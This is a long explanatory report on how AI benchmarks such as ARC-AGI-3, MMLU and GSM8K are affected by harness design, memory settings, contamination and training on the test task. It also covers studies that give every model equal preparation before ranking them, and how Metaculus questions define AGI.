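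The 2026 contest ran the programs offline on open models. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won again, with 72.56 percent on the private games. No one won the $700,000 grand prize. Frieder's entry scored 75.56 on the leaderboard visible to entrants during the contest. In it, several agents play in short bursts of actions and record which rules they have confirmed or ruled out, along with reusable scripts. The entry ran on one graphics processor in nine hours.

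ARC Prize separates systems like these from ordinary models, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes contest systems as "purpose-built". Yet their scores did not collapse on games their developers had never seen. They are close to those of the leading commercial models in ARC Prize's standard test, for which Faisal gives 70.3 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 81.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. The comparison is rough because the hidden sets differ. Still, it would be surprising if an open model made to fit on a single processor had done this well with only a five-sentence prompt. Running the same open models on the hidden games without their harnesses would test this, but neither Faisal nor Frieder gives such a score.

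The contest also gives some support to falcor84's view that hidden games punish bad preparation. ARC Prize's account of the leading entries in June 2026 includes several cases:

- Tufa Labs, then in first place with a 27-billion-parameter model that played by writing Python, found that hand-made tools made the model worse. It credited better models and the use of images for most of its gains.
- Reki, in second place, had built in a preference for clicking on small, rare-coloured shapes that looked like buttons, and a rule to stop clicking on kinds of object that never reacted.
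- The third-placed entry had extra machinery for generating and comparing possible moves, but its best run had all of it turned off. Its developer also found that results on the public games were a poor guide to the leaderboard.

Hidden games therefore reduced the value of elaborate handcrafting and of tuning on the public set. But Reki's preference for button-like shapes is knowledge that could help across many hidden games, and second place suggests that it did no great harm. ARC Prize could drop the ban if it only wanted to stop developers from fitting their systems to particular games. However, hidden games don't stop developers from preparing for the format, which is the stronger argument for the ban because the leaderboard is supposed to compare models.

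### Models that may have practised the format

The ban has a large gap, because ARC Prize can check the software around a model but not how the model was trained. ARC Prize defines training on synthetic games that resemble the benchmark's as domain-specific overfitting, the same fault as a specialized harness. But a company could train a model on a million invented games, offer it through an ordinary API, and have it pass as unprepared, while a small developer who wrote a page of advice for a model would have to use the community leaderboard.

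Scores on the official test rose quickly after the first few months. The figures below are for the semi-private games. The first is from *ARC-AGI-3*, the second is from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the rest are from Zeng and colleagues, Strands Agents and Faisal.

| Date (2026) | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
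| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The pattern is consistent with companies training models on games of this kind once the format was public, but also with models simply getting better at exploring and planning, as they did in many other fields that year. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) raises the narrower concern that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out after the public games, may have been trained on material about those games. The study kept the benchmark's name and the games' codes out of its prompts, but a model could still recognize a game from how it looks or behaves.

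Frieder's entry shows that training for the format is practical. He recorded his agents' play and used the recordings for reinforcement learning, and one of his submissions switched to the resulting weights after six hours. The model did not train on the test games, so this was domain-specific preparation, which the contest allows.

A little evidence suggests that practice on some games does not easily help with others. *Continual-ARC* (2026) tested an agent running on Kimi K3.1 Pro that kept what it had learned from one game to the next. On games it had already seen, the agent spent 13 percent less than a version that started fresh each time, but it saved nothing on held-out games. That agent learned by storing information, though, and a company that trains a model's weights on far more games might get a different result.

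ARC Prize tracks the gap between public and hidden scores as a sign of overfitting, but the gap is hard to interpret on ARC-AGI-3 because ARC Prize has contradicted itself about which set is harder. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33 percent on the public games and 7.78 percent on the semi-private ones. In the launch paper, ARC Prize calls the public set "materially easier" and the private games significantly more difficult. In its testing policy, as of November 2026, it calls the public games harder and expects higher scores on the semi-private ones.

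Sol's gap needs no special explanation if the launch paper is right, but if the policy is right, the gap runs in the wrong direction and is a mild sign that the model had already seen the public games. With 25 games in one set and 55 in the other, chance could also produce a difference of this size. The policy gives no reason for the change. ARC Prize may have revised its view after seeing more results, but results from models that may have practised on the public games are a poor measure of those games' difficulty. In September 2026, ARC Prize also began to report a second set of official scores from runs in which models keep their hidden reasoning between turns.

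## The dispute over memory settings on ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize introduced the second set of scores after OpenAI argued that the official test made models forget too much. In May 2026 ARC Prize had studied 160 recorded attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored under half a percent, to find out where they went wrong. That analysis prompted OpenAI to examine its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8 percent on the hidden games. Sol's trouble with small puzzle games was surprising because it had finished *Pokémon FireRed* and solved an open problem in mathematics. OpenAI concluded in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in late July, that much of the trouble came from the harness.

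### What the official harness discarded

A language model retains nothing from one request to the next, so before each move in a game, the harness has to send it the current board and whatever information about earlier play it is meant to have. ARC Prize's harness sent earlier boards, earlier moves and the short replies the model had written with those moves. According to OpenAI, the harness lost information in two ways.

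First, it discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol reasons in hidden text before it writes a visible reply. Suppose that on move 12 Sol presses a key and sees a block slide until it hits a wall. It works out privately that blocks always slide this way and that four more moves will get one to the exit, but its reply may contain only the name of a key and a few words. On move 13 it receives the boards and that reply, but not the rule or the plan, so it has to work out both again.

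Second, the harness used rolling truncation, which dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A board has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, at most 42 boards fit. NVIDIA's AVO agent, which played the public games very efficiently, averaged 36 actions per level. A model that played equally well would lose nearly all the boards from one level by the end of the next, even though later levels build on earlier ones.

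A model could get around both problems by writing its rules and plans into its visible replies and copying them forward. Some models did this more readily than others. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT and Gemini models had responded to the original prompt differently from the rest. ARC Prize therefore reworded the prompt to invite models to carry notes forward, but Sol still struggled.

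### Retained reasoning and compaction

OpenAI replaced these two mechanisms with two settings from its own API. With retained reasoning, the model's hidden reasoning from earlier turns stays in the conversation, and the model can use it on the next move. A developer switches this on by passing the identifier of the previous response. With compaction, a summary replaces a conversation that has grown too long, so the model loses detail but keeps the main points. OpenAI trains its models to work with both settings and uses them in ChatGPT and Codex.

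On the 25 public games, the two settings together raised Sol's score from 13.3 to 38.3 percent and cut its output tokens to about a sixth. Sol spent less time thinking before each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first on the official leaderboard. OpenAI also estimated from ARC Prize's records of human play that the average tester would score 48 percent, about 10 points more than Sol.

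OpenAI ran this comparison itself, on games that had been public for four months. Sol may have learned something about those games in training, but that would apply to both runs, so it does not easily explain the difference. The comparison did not measure how much the settings would have helped Sol on hidden games.

### Where Chollet draws the line

ARC Prize answered that it leaves provider-specific settings out of its official scores to keep comparisons fair. In the company blog Noqta's paraphrase, ARC Prize holds that a leaderboard entry should consist of a model and its reasoning settings, tested by the same method for every provider.

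Chollet then gave a more precise rule, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out any harness that is "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or has knowledge of its format built in. He allowed general-purpose API settings if they were available to every API user and had not been developed for ARC-AGI-3. He accepted that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this tolerable if ARC Prize clearly reported the settings and the cost. The Decoder took this as a concession that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

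According to The Decoder, it was also unclear whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of API that lacked features Anthropic's API already offered. If so, Sol and Claude Opus 5 had not competed on equal terms even in the official test, which used a common interface.

### GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, ARC Prize tested it both ways on the semi-private games. It calls its own minimal interface the Standard harness. The alternative, the Provider Adapter harness, uses the company's features for preserving hidden reasoning and compacting long conversations. ARC Prize published these results (costs are rounded to the nearest $100):

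| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

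In the Standard harness, Astra's score depended heavily on its reasoning effort, but with the adapter it scored at least 96.7 percent at every effort level. ARC Prize runs each configuration only once, so the small differences between the adapter scores mean little. The adapter was also cheaper at every effort level. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort level, it used 49 percent fewer tokens with the adapter and finished about 3.7 times as fast.

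The bottom row is odd because Astra did twice as well in the Standard harness with reasoning set to none as it did at low effort. A possible explanation, consistent with OpenAI's diagnosis, is that a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the Standard harness carries forward.

But the same row suggests that lost reasoning was only part of the problem. If Astra had no hidden reasoning to lose at this setting, the adapter's 61-point advantage must have come from something else, probably the way the adapter handled older parts of the conversation. Running Astra with each memory setting alone would show how much each contributes.

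All twelve runs cost more than the $10,000 that ARC Prize's testing policy allows for a single run. The 99.9 percent run cost about $340 per game, whereas ARC Prize had paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game finished.

### Two scores, and no claim of AGI

ARC Prize decided to publish both kinds of result from then on, with labels, because they measure different things. The Standard harness measures how models compare when they all get the same minimal interface, while the adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its own provider designed for it.

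ARC Prize also conceded that it had been wrong to predict, before the launch, that AI would still need more actions than people even in games it could finish. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average.

Even so, ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI. It had said at the benchmark's launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and pointed out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, disputed the AGI claims of OpenAI's Greg Brockman on similar grounds. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive but expected many failures on open-ended tasks, and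 thought the key question was how robustly Astra could model new environments.

### Headlines that mixed the set-ups

Few readers of the news would have known that these scores came from different tests. The Decoder's July headline reported OpenAI's claim that Sol beat Opus 5, and the article compared Sol's 38.3 percent with Opus 5's 30.2 percent. Sol's score came from public games with OpenAI's settings, while Opus 5's came from hidden games in the official harness. If OpenAI's settings had raised Sol's score on the hidden games by the same factor as on the public ones, Sol would have scored about 22 percent on the hidden games, below Opus 5.

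In September, people commonly compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent. Both scores came from hidden games, but only Astra had the adapter. The technology site TNW published the comparison and later corrected it in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

| Comparison | What differed besides the model |
|---|---|
| Sol 38.3%, Opus 5 30.2% | The harness and the set of games |
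| Astra 99.9%, Sol 7.8% | The harness |
| Astra 62.7%, Sol 7.8% | Nothing that ARC Prize reported |

The last comparison still shows an eightfold increase in two months, so the adapter cannot explain all of Astra's result. Sol had much the same memory features in OpenAI's July experiment and reached only 38.3 percent, though that experiment used the public games.

Some journalists and developers immediately recognized that the higher score came from OpenAI's harness. Willison pointed this out on his blog, and Buntz (2026) put the distinction in the headline of an article in *R&D World*. TNW reports that the draft OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6 percent, the adapter score at maximum effort, while the published announcement gave the higher score.

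### A different leader in each harness

By November, which company was ahead also depended on the harness. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of all its scores, has a single column for ARC-AGI-3 and no harness labels. Its figures for OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are far above those models' scores in the Standard harness, so the figures presumably come from the adapter. In the Standard harness, Faisal gives 70.3 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 81.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, gives 79 percent for Fable. The two Fable figures may come from different levels of reasoning effort.

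| Model | Standard harness | Score in ARC Prize's table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.00% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% or 81.2% | 97.72% |

Fable leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about ten points in the Standard harness. In ARC Prize's table, Astra leads Fable by about two points, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon between them at 99.09 percent. The scores in that table are so close to the maximum that they hardly separate the leading models, whereas scores in the Standard harness still do.

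The unlabelled column also undermines ARC Prize's decision to keep the two kinds of score apart. The official table lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78 percent and GPT-6 at 99.95 percent, so readers can make the same comparison that TNW had to correct.

### Whether memory counts as preparation

Retained reasoning and compaction help a system keep what it learns from playing, but they contain no information about ARC's games. A purpose-built harness, by contrast, might include instructions to look for buttons or to treat the first level as a tutorial. The two memory settings add almost nothing to what Chollet's formula counts as priors, because a program that summarizes conversations supplies hardly any of the solution to a puzzle about sliding blocks.

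The same features also help on other tasks. OpenAI says one of its models had earlier scored unexpectedly low on another public benchmark, also because the harness dropped its reasoning. METR would probably class this as a spurious failure, since a small fix prevents it on nearly any long task. By that standard, ARC Prize's original harness understated what Sol could do.

However, Chollet's rule depends on who built a feature and why, so it can allow one feature and forbid another that does the same job. The complete record of play in the Duke team's harness is also a way to stop a model from forgetting, but the team developed it for ARC-AGI-3, so it counts as custom-made. If OpenAI had offered the same record as an option in its API for all customers, Chollet's rule would allow it.

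A gain from a feature that a company built for programmers and office workers is more likely to carry over to other work, because the company would not have kept the feature if they had not found it useful. But a feature's origin is only a rough guide to whether its gains will carry over. A small team can invent a generally useful form of memory while working on ARC, and a large company could adjust its compaction to preserve the details that matter in ARC-like games, then offer it to everyone. ARC Prize can check whether a setting is publicly available, but it has no comparable way to check what the company tested that setting on.

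The adapter also makes a run harder to inspect. In the Standard harness, ARC Prize can read everything a model carries from one move to the next. Astra's notes there included its own shorthand, such as "L8: hub q2" for the level and the position of a rotating part. With the adapter, Astra also carries forward reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see. This could make contamination harder to detect, because ARC Prize's best evidence that Gemini 3 knew the ARC format came from text the model wrote while solving a puzzle.

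### The comparison with human players

Under its testing policy, ARC Prize tries to use "the exact same testing procedure for all test-takers", whether human or AI, so that nobody benefits from extra information or advice. Its human testers could remember their thoughts and plans from one move to the next, rather than having to work from a list of past moves.

On this point, the adapter is closer to the human test. A person playing under the Standard harness would be like a patient with severe amnesia who relies on written notes, and a low score would be weak evidence about their ability to work out rules.

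Neither harness fully matches the conditions of the human testers. The testers had no scratch pad, while models in either harness can write notes. Retained reasoning also preserves a model's earlier thoughts word for word until compaction shortens them, and few people could recall their thoughts so exactly after a hundred moves. The adapter therefore removes a handicap that people did not have, but it may also give models an advantage over them. ARC Prize is stricter about code, such as the maze solvers and route planners that Astra wrote for itself in the Duke team's harness.

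Supporters of the Standard harness can reply that a person's memory is part of the person, while an adapter is software outside the model. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, which is a reasonable expectation. An able person who knew they would forget everything except their notes would learn to take good ones. Astra took notes well enough to score 62.7 percent, and Fable 5.2 takes them better.

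### Testing a model or a whole system

No test of this kind can measure the model alone, although the reply assumes that the Standard harness does. A model that retains nothing between requests can only play a long game if some software sends it a record of what has happened. The Standard harness does this too, and someone at ARC Prize had to choose how much history to send and what to delete. Every company gets the same software, but its effects are not neutral, because a model that habitually writes its plans into its replies loses less than one trained to rely on hidden reasoning.

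OpenAI sells the memory features as well as the model, and uses them in ChatGPT and Codex, so TNW is only half right to conclude that an "assembled system" earned the 99.9 percent while OpenAI sells a model. The adapter score is more relevant to someone deciding whether to use Astra for a long task. The standard score is more useful for comparing how well models perform with the same limited support, including models from companies that don't offer such features.

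ARC Prize could also write its own summarizing software and give every model the same summaries. Models would then keep a record of their early moves, and no company would get a special adapter. The summaries could not include hidden reasoning, which ARC Prize never sees and only the companies' own systems can preserve. Models would also differ in how well they used the summaries, depending on whether they had trained with anything similar.

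## Giving every model the same preparation before the test

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same software, but it cannot give them the same training. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that most developers publish no figures on the overlap between their training data and the tests, and that outsiders cannot measure it without the data. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen therefore accept that developers will train for the test. Instead of a ban, they proposed giving every model the same further training for the test before comparing scores.

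### Practice without a leak

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a test's tasks during training (*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, 2024). It does not require contamination, in which the test's own questions or answers get into the training data. For example, a developer who expects a model to be tested on multiple-choice exams can train it on 100,000 quiz questions from elsewhere, and its exam score will probably rise even though none of the exam's questions were in the training data.

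Many developers do something like this during pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Qwen's developers added examples of instructions and responses. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their text to look more like question answering. The Gemma and Llama 3 teams chose their data mixes partly by checking which ones led to the best benchmark results.

Searching for leaked questions does not reveal whether a model has practised the type of task being tested. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared its 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, including three versions of Terminal-Bench. A model trained on tasks that pass this check has still practised working in a terminal. *Soft contamination* examines an intermediate case, in which training items match test questions in substance but not in wording, and how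 far such items help with other questions of the same type.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not consider training on the test task cheating. They compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which left some runners better prepared for the thin air. The organizers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

### Older and newer models at equal compute

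To measure how much such practice matters, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, which have had pretraining but no later tuning. They used GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. They divided the models into those from before November 2023 and those from after, because developers' reports began to mention these training practices around then.

Newer models might do better only because their developers used more computing power. The researchers therefore estimated each model's training compute from its size and the amount of text it had learned from, and fitted the equation

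$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

A is accuracy, C is compute, and r is the score from guessing. c_e is the amount of compute, on a log scale, at which scores begin to rise above guessing, α is how fast they rise after that, and ε is random error. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute.

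That lead was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the difference between the two groups shrank to half a percentage point on each test, which is small enough to be due to chance.

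| Comparison | Test | Gap before equal training | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older base models | MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 |
| Newer and older base models | GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Newer and older chat models (36 models) | MMLU | 6.3 | 0.1 |
| Newer and older chat models (36 models) | GSM8K | 15.4 | 2.7 |
| Older models with and without added practice | MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Older models with and without added practice | GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |

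The last two rows are a check on the method. The researchers gave some copies of the older models extra practice, which produced a lead similar to that of the newer models. Training both groups further removed the lead.

Another experiment changed only the format of the questions. ARC-Challenge (a set of school science questions, unrelated to Chollet's puzzles) and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, normally score a model by which answer it rates as the most probable continuation of the question. The newer models had no significant lead in that format. When the researchers listed the options by letter, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. On MMLU itself, removing the lettered options cut their lead to 0.8 points. A lead that came from memorized questions or greater knowledge should have appeared in both formats, so the newer models were mainly better at multiple choice.

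Large models still beat small ones after heavy fine-tuning, and accuracy followed compute more closely than before. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that comparing models at equal training compute leaves out one real improvement. Llama 3 8B nearly matches Llama 2 70B, which took a similar amount of compute to train, and it is much cheaper to run because it is about a ninth of the size.

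The correction also worked less well on some harder tests. On MMLU Pro, the newer models' lead fell only from 3.6 to 2.4 points, perhaps because its questions have ten options and most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers cut the test to four options, the remaining lead was no longer significant. On GPQA, the lead fell from 1.4 points to 0.2, so the makers' restrictions on access to the questions had not stopped developers from preparing models for that type of question.

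### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

On some benchmarks, small models do no better than guessing, but scores climb quickly once models pass a certain size. Researchers call this emergence, and it worries people who want to predict what larger models will be able to do.

Before practice, the older models began to beat guessing on MMLU at around 10²² operations of training compute, roughly the scale of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. After equal practice on 64,000 questions, they did so at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, the scale of a model with 410 million parameters. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute explained 63 percent of the variation in scores before practice and 95 percent after.

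Performance therefore seemed to rise suddenly partly because small models had relevant knowledge but could not use it in this format. Other researchers had blamed the scoring, since accuracy gives no credit for nearly right answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried a smoother measure on MMLU and still found the sharp rise.

### How a ranking can flip

Suppose two models take a test with four options per question. Model A knows 60 percent of the answers and has practised multiple choice a great deal, so it can use what it knows 95 percent of the time. Model B knows 70 percent but has rarely seen lettered options, and can use what it knows only half the time. If each model guesses whenever it can't use an answer, its expected score is

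$$S = kf + \frac{1 - kf}{4}$$

where k is the share of answers it knows and f is how often it can use them.

| | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released (f = 0.95 and 0.5) | 67.8% | 51.3% | A |
| After light practice (f = 1 and 0.8) | 70.0% | 67.0% | A |
| After full practice (f = 1 for both) | 70.0% | 77.5% | B |

The practice taught neither model any new facts and only let B use what it already knew. The amount of practice also matters. In the middle row, both models received the same amount, but B had not finished learning the format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues explicitly assume that practice eventually stops helping and that they gave enough of it to reach that point. The older models caught up on MMLU and GSM8K, which is some evidence that the practice was sufficient on those benchmarks.

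Rankings of real models can also flip. In a later study from the same institute, Pythia-12B ranked 23rd of 61 models on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, and Qwen1.5-14B ranked 50th. After both had trained on NQ-Open's practice questions, Qwen ranked 14th and Pythia 33rd.

### Agreement across 24 benchmarks

That study is Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, first released as a preprint in July 2025. (Its lead author, Guanhua Zhang, is not the Zhang of the GSM1k study or of *Position*.) The researchers tested whether equal preparation would also make different benchmarks agree about which models are better. They fine-tuned each of the 61 models separately on the training questions of each of 24 benchmarks, for a total of 1,464 fine-tuned models. In each case, they chose the best version on a validation set and scored it on that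 benchmark's test questions.

The researchers measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's τ, which is the number of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average across benchmarks was 0.52 for the models as released and 0.76 after equal training, which means that two benchmarks agreed on the order of 76 percent of model pairs on average before the training and 88 percent after it. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

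NQ-Open's average agreement with the other benchmarks rose the most, from 0.23 to 0.74. Even the two mathematics tests agreed at only 0.55 before the preparation, compared with 0.84 after it. Showing each model five worked examples in the prompt, a much lighter form of preparation, raised the overall average to only 0.61.

### One underlying factor, and how much of it is size

Zhang and colleagues then used principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that account for most of the variation in a table of scores. The largest component explained 70 percent of the variation for the models as released and 86 percent after equal training. Among the Qwen models alone, it explained 93 percent after equal training. They conclude that one factor dominates model potential, their term for how well a model can do after adaptation. They suggest the smaller components in ordinary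 scores may partly reflect which tests each model had been prepared for.

To check whether fine-tuning had created this order, the researchers measured how well each base model predicted recent ordinary text before that training. That ranking agreed with the later benchmark rankings at 0.78, so much of the order already existed. The figure was only 0.51 for models that developers had tuned to follow instructions.

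The common factor rises with training compute, and this makes the result less useful than it first appears. The 61 models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and almost any reasonable test will rank a model with 14 billion above one with 70 million. Agreement was much lower among models of similar size:

| Parameters | Agreement as released | After equal training |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 0.38 | 0.65 |
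| 1 to 2 billion | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 billion | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 billion | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 billion | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 billion | 0.15 | 0.43 |

Equal training helped in every group, but two benchmarks would still disagree about more than a third of the pairs of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues expected this drop in agreement because size is the main thing that separates models. However, someone choosing a model often has a fixed budget and must compare models of about the same size. What remains of the factor may come from data quality or design, and Zhang (2026) calls its nature an open question in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*.

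*MMEarth-Bench* (2026), a study of satellite-image models, found something similar. After researchers fine-tuned the models on the same data, the same five models took the top five places on all five tasks. But three different models came first on at least one task, and the best model overall came first on none.

Scores on different benchmarks also agree a good deal without equal training. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a system that predicts a model's missing scores from known ones. The system ordered 92.1 percent of model pairs correctly when their true scores were at least five points apart. The figure of 76 percent includes pairs that are nearly tied, so the two results are compatible, but this one suggests that existing leaderboards are more consistent about large differences than an average τ of 0.52 implies.

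### Further tests in 2026

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, reproduced the main effect with a different kind of practice. They object that equal preparation depends on which practice material the tester picks. They fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources, and its accuracy on the MATH500 test varied by more than 16 points. Because they tried this on only one model, the result does not show that rankings would change as much as scores.

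Their alternative needs no separate training set:

1. The model practises on one question with a known answer, to learn the format.
2. It then answers the test questions many times without being told the answers, and the training rewards it for agreeing with its own most common answer.

Giving every model the same preparation also made the rankings on two mathematics tests more alike. Practising on test questions could contaminate the results, so Wang and Heckel let models practise on half of MATH500 and scored them on both halves. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

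Wang and Heckel then compared a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with versions that other researchers had trained to reason better. In the published results, those versions led by 27 points on average. After all the models had equal practice, the lead nearly disappeared. Some of the original gap may come from different test conditions, because Wang and Heckel took the earlier figures from other papers. One family, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept its advantage. Its developers had trained it on the output of a much stronger model, and Wang and Heckel think this taught it reasoning that models could not learn from practice with the format.

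The amount of training can also determine which model does better. *No Second Run* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned different base models on the same data from one field to compare what they call learning aptitude. A model that started lower could overtake one that started higher, but only after enough training.

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats deliberately training on benchmark datasets as manipulation of a leaderboard. In its mathematical model, a developer chooses which datasets to train on, with a cost for each, while the official test procedure stays the same for everyone. This practice gives the developer's model an advantage over rivals that have not practised. The advantage would mostly disappear if the official procedure included the same practice for every model, so the paper's view of ordinary leaderboards is compatible with the Tübingen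 group's remedy.

### What equal preparation cannot measure

The most practical obstacle is that companies with the strongest models often do not let outsiders fine-tune them freely. All 61 models in the second study had published weights, and none had more than 14 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues blame the providers and reply that such tests would give them a reason to allow fine-tuning. That may be fair, but it does not help anyone who has to compare the strongest models now. For example, training o3's rivals on the same 300 ARC tasks would have been a natural way to settle the argument over o3's score, but ARC Prize could not do that through an ordinary API.

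Many newer benchmarks also come without training questions. Zhang and colleagues ask designers to supply some, and Wang and Heckel's method needs only one answered question. Fine-tuning also takes a lot of computing time, about 10,000 hours on high-end graphics processors in the first study. Zhang and colleagues argue that testers could offset this by running fewer benchmarks, because one ranking would predict the others. The figures for models of similar size make that doubtful when models have similar scores. Almost all the evidence comes from short questions. Only two of the 24 benchmarks required the model to write out an answer, and none tested agents on long tasks.

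Fine-tuning also changes the product being tested. A hospital that will use a model as sold needs to know how that version performs, including whether it can handle an unfamiliar form. LM-Harmony, the Tübingen group's leaderboard, compares the choice of model to choosing between a weak student who crammed and a strong one who came unprepared. Someone who plans to train the model on their own data should prefer the strong student, but someone who needs answers tomorrow might reasonably prefer the one who crammed. Zhang and colleagues accept this and recommend reporting scores both with and without fine-tuning.

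ARC-AGI-3 tests how models handle unfamiliar games. If every model had practised on thousands of such games, the comparison would be fairer, but that kind of game would no longer be new to any of them. Testers could restore some novelty by adding a new kind of game after the shared practice, but a company that had privately trained its model on more kinds of game would then have an advantage again.

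## Definitions of AGI and forecasting questions that exclude purpose-built systems

The Tübingen researchers could control how models were prepared because they ran the tests themselves. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive, and arguments over whether a model like GPT-6 Astra already qualifies, involve no such test, so anyone who wants to exclude purpose-built systems has to do it in the wording of a definition.

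### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where people forecast future events. Two of its long-running questions ask when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first "weakly general" AI system and the first general AI system. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the original wording of the weak-AGI question, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* has the wording of the general-AI question. Each question lists four tests, all of which a single system must pass.

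| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass for human in a Turing test that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass for human during two hours of text, images and audio with judges who try hard to unmask it |
| Language or knowledge | At least 90% on Winograd schemas, which ask what a word such as "it" refers to | At least 75% on every subject in MMLU, and 90% on average |
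| Problem solving | Match the 75th percentile of students on SAT mathematics, from images of the pages | At least 90% on interview-level programming problems, counting only the first answer |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, using robot hardware |

Both questions require a "unified" system, not one "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems specialized to tasks like the above". A unified system should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam problem, for example, or name the objects it sees while it plays the game or builds the car. Without this requirement, a developer could meet the criteria with four narrow programs and a switch that selects among them, as in the "big switch approach" to IQ tests.

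The original weak-AGI question also limited practice to fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data and 100 hours of play on the Atari game. Developers could train the system on any other mathematics problems that were "arguably distinct" from SAT exams, which allowed the kind of practice that gave newer models their lead on GSM8K. The general-AI question has no limits on practice.

A developer can settle either question by demonstrating a system that passes, or by stating confidently and credibly that an existing system would. If people dispute whether a system meets the weak-AGI criteria, the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author decide by majority vote. For the general-AI question, such a vote can settle it without a demonstration. The answer is the date on which someone first publicly described the qualifying system, so it may already have passed.

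### Separate models, fine-tuning and tools

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four weak-AGI tests as passed. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. Three different models do not count as one system under the unity clause. A newer model could probably pass all three tests, but someone would still have to demonstrate it or vouch for it. Individual tests are easier to settle. For example, isinlor's (2020) Metaculus question about MMLU has already resolved, with the date 20 June 2025.

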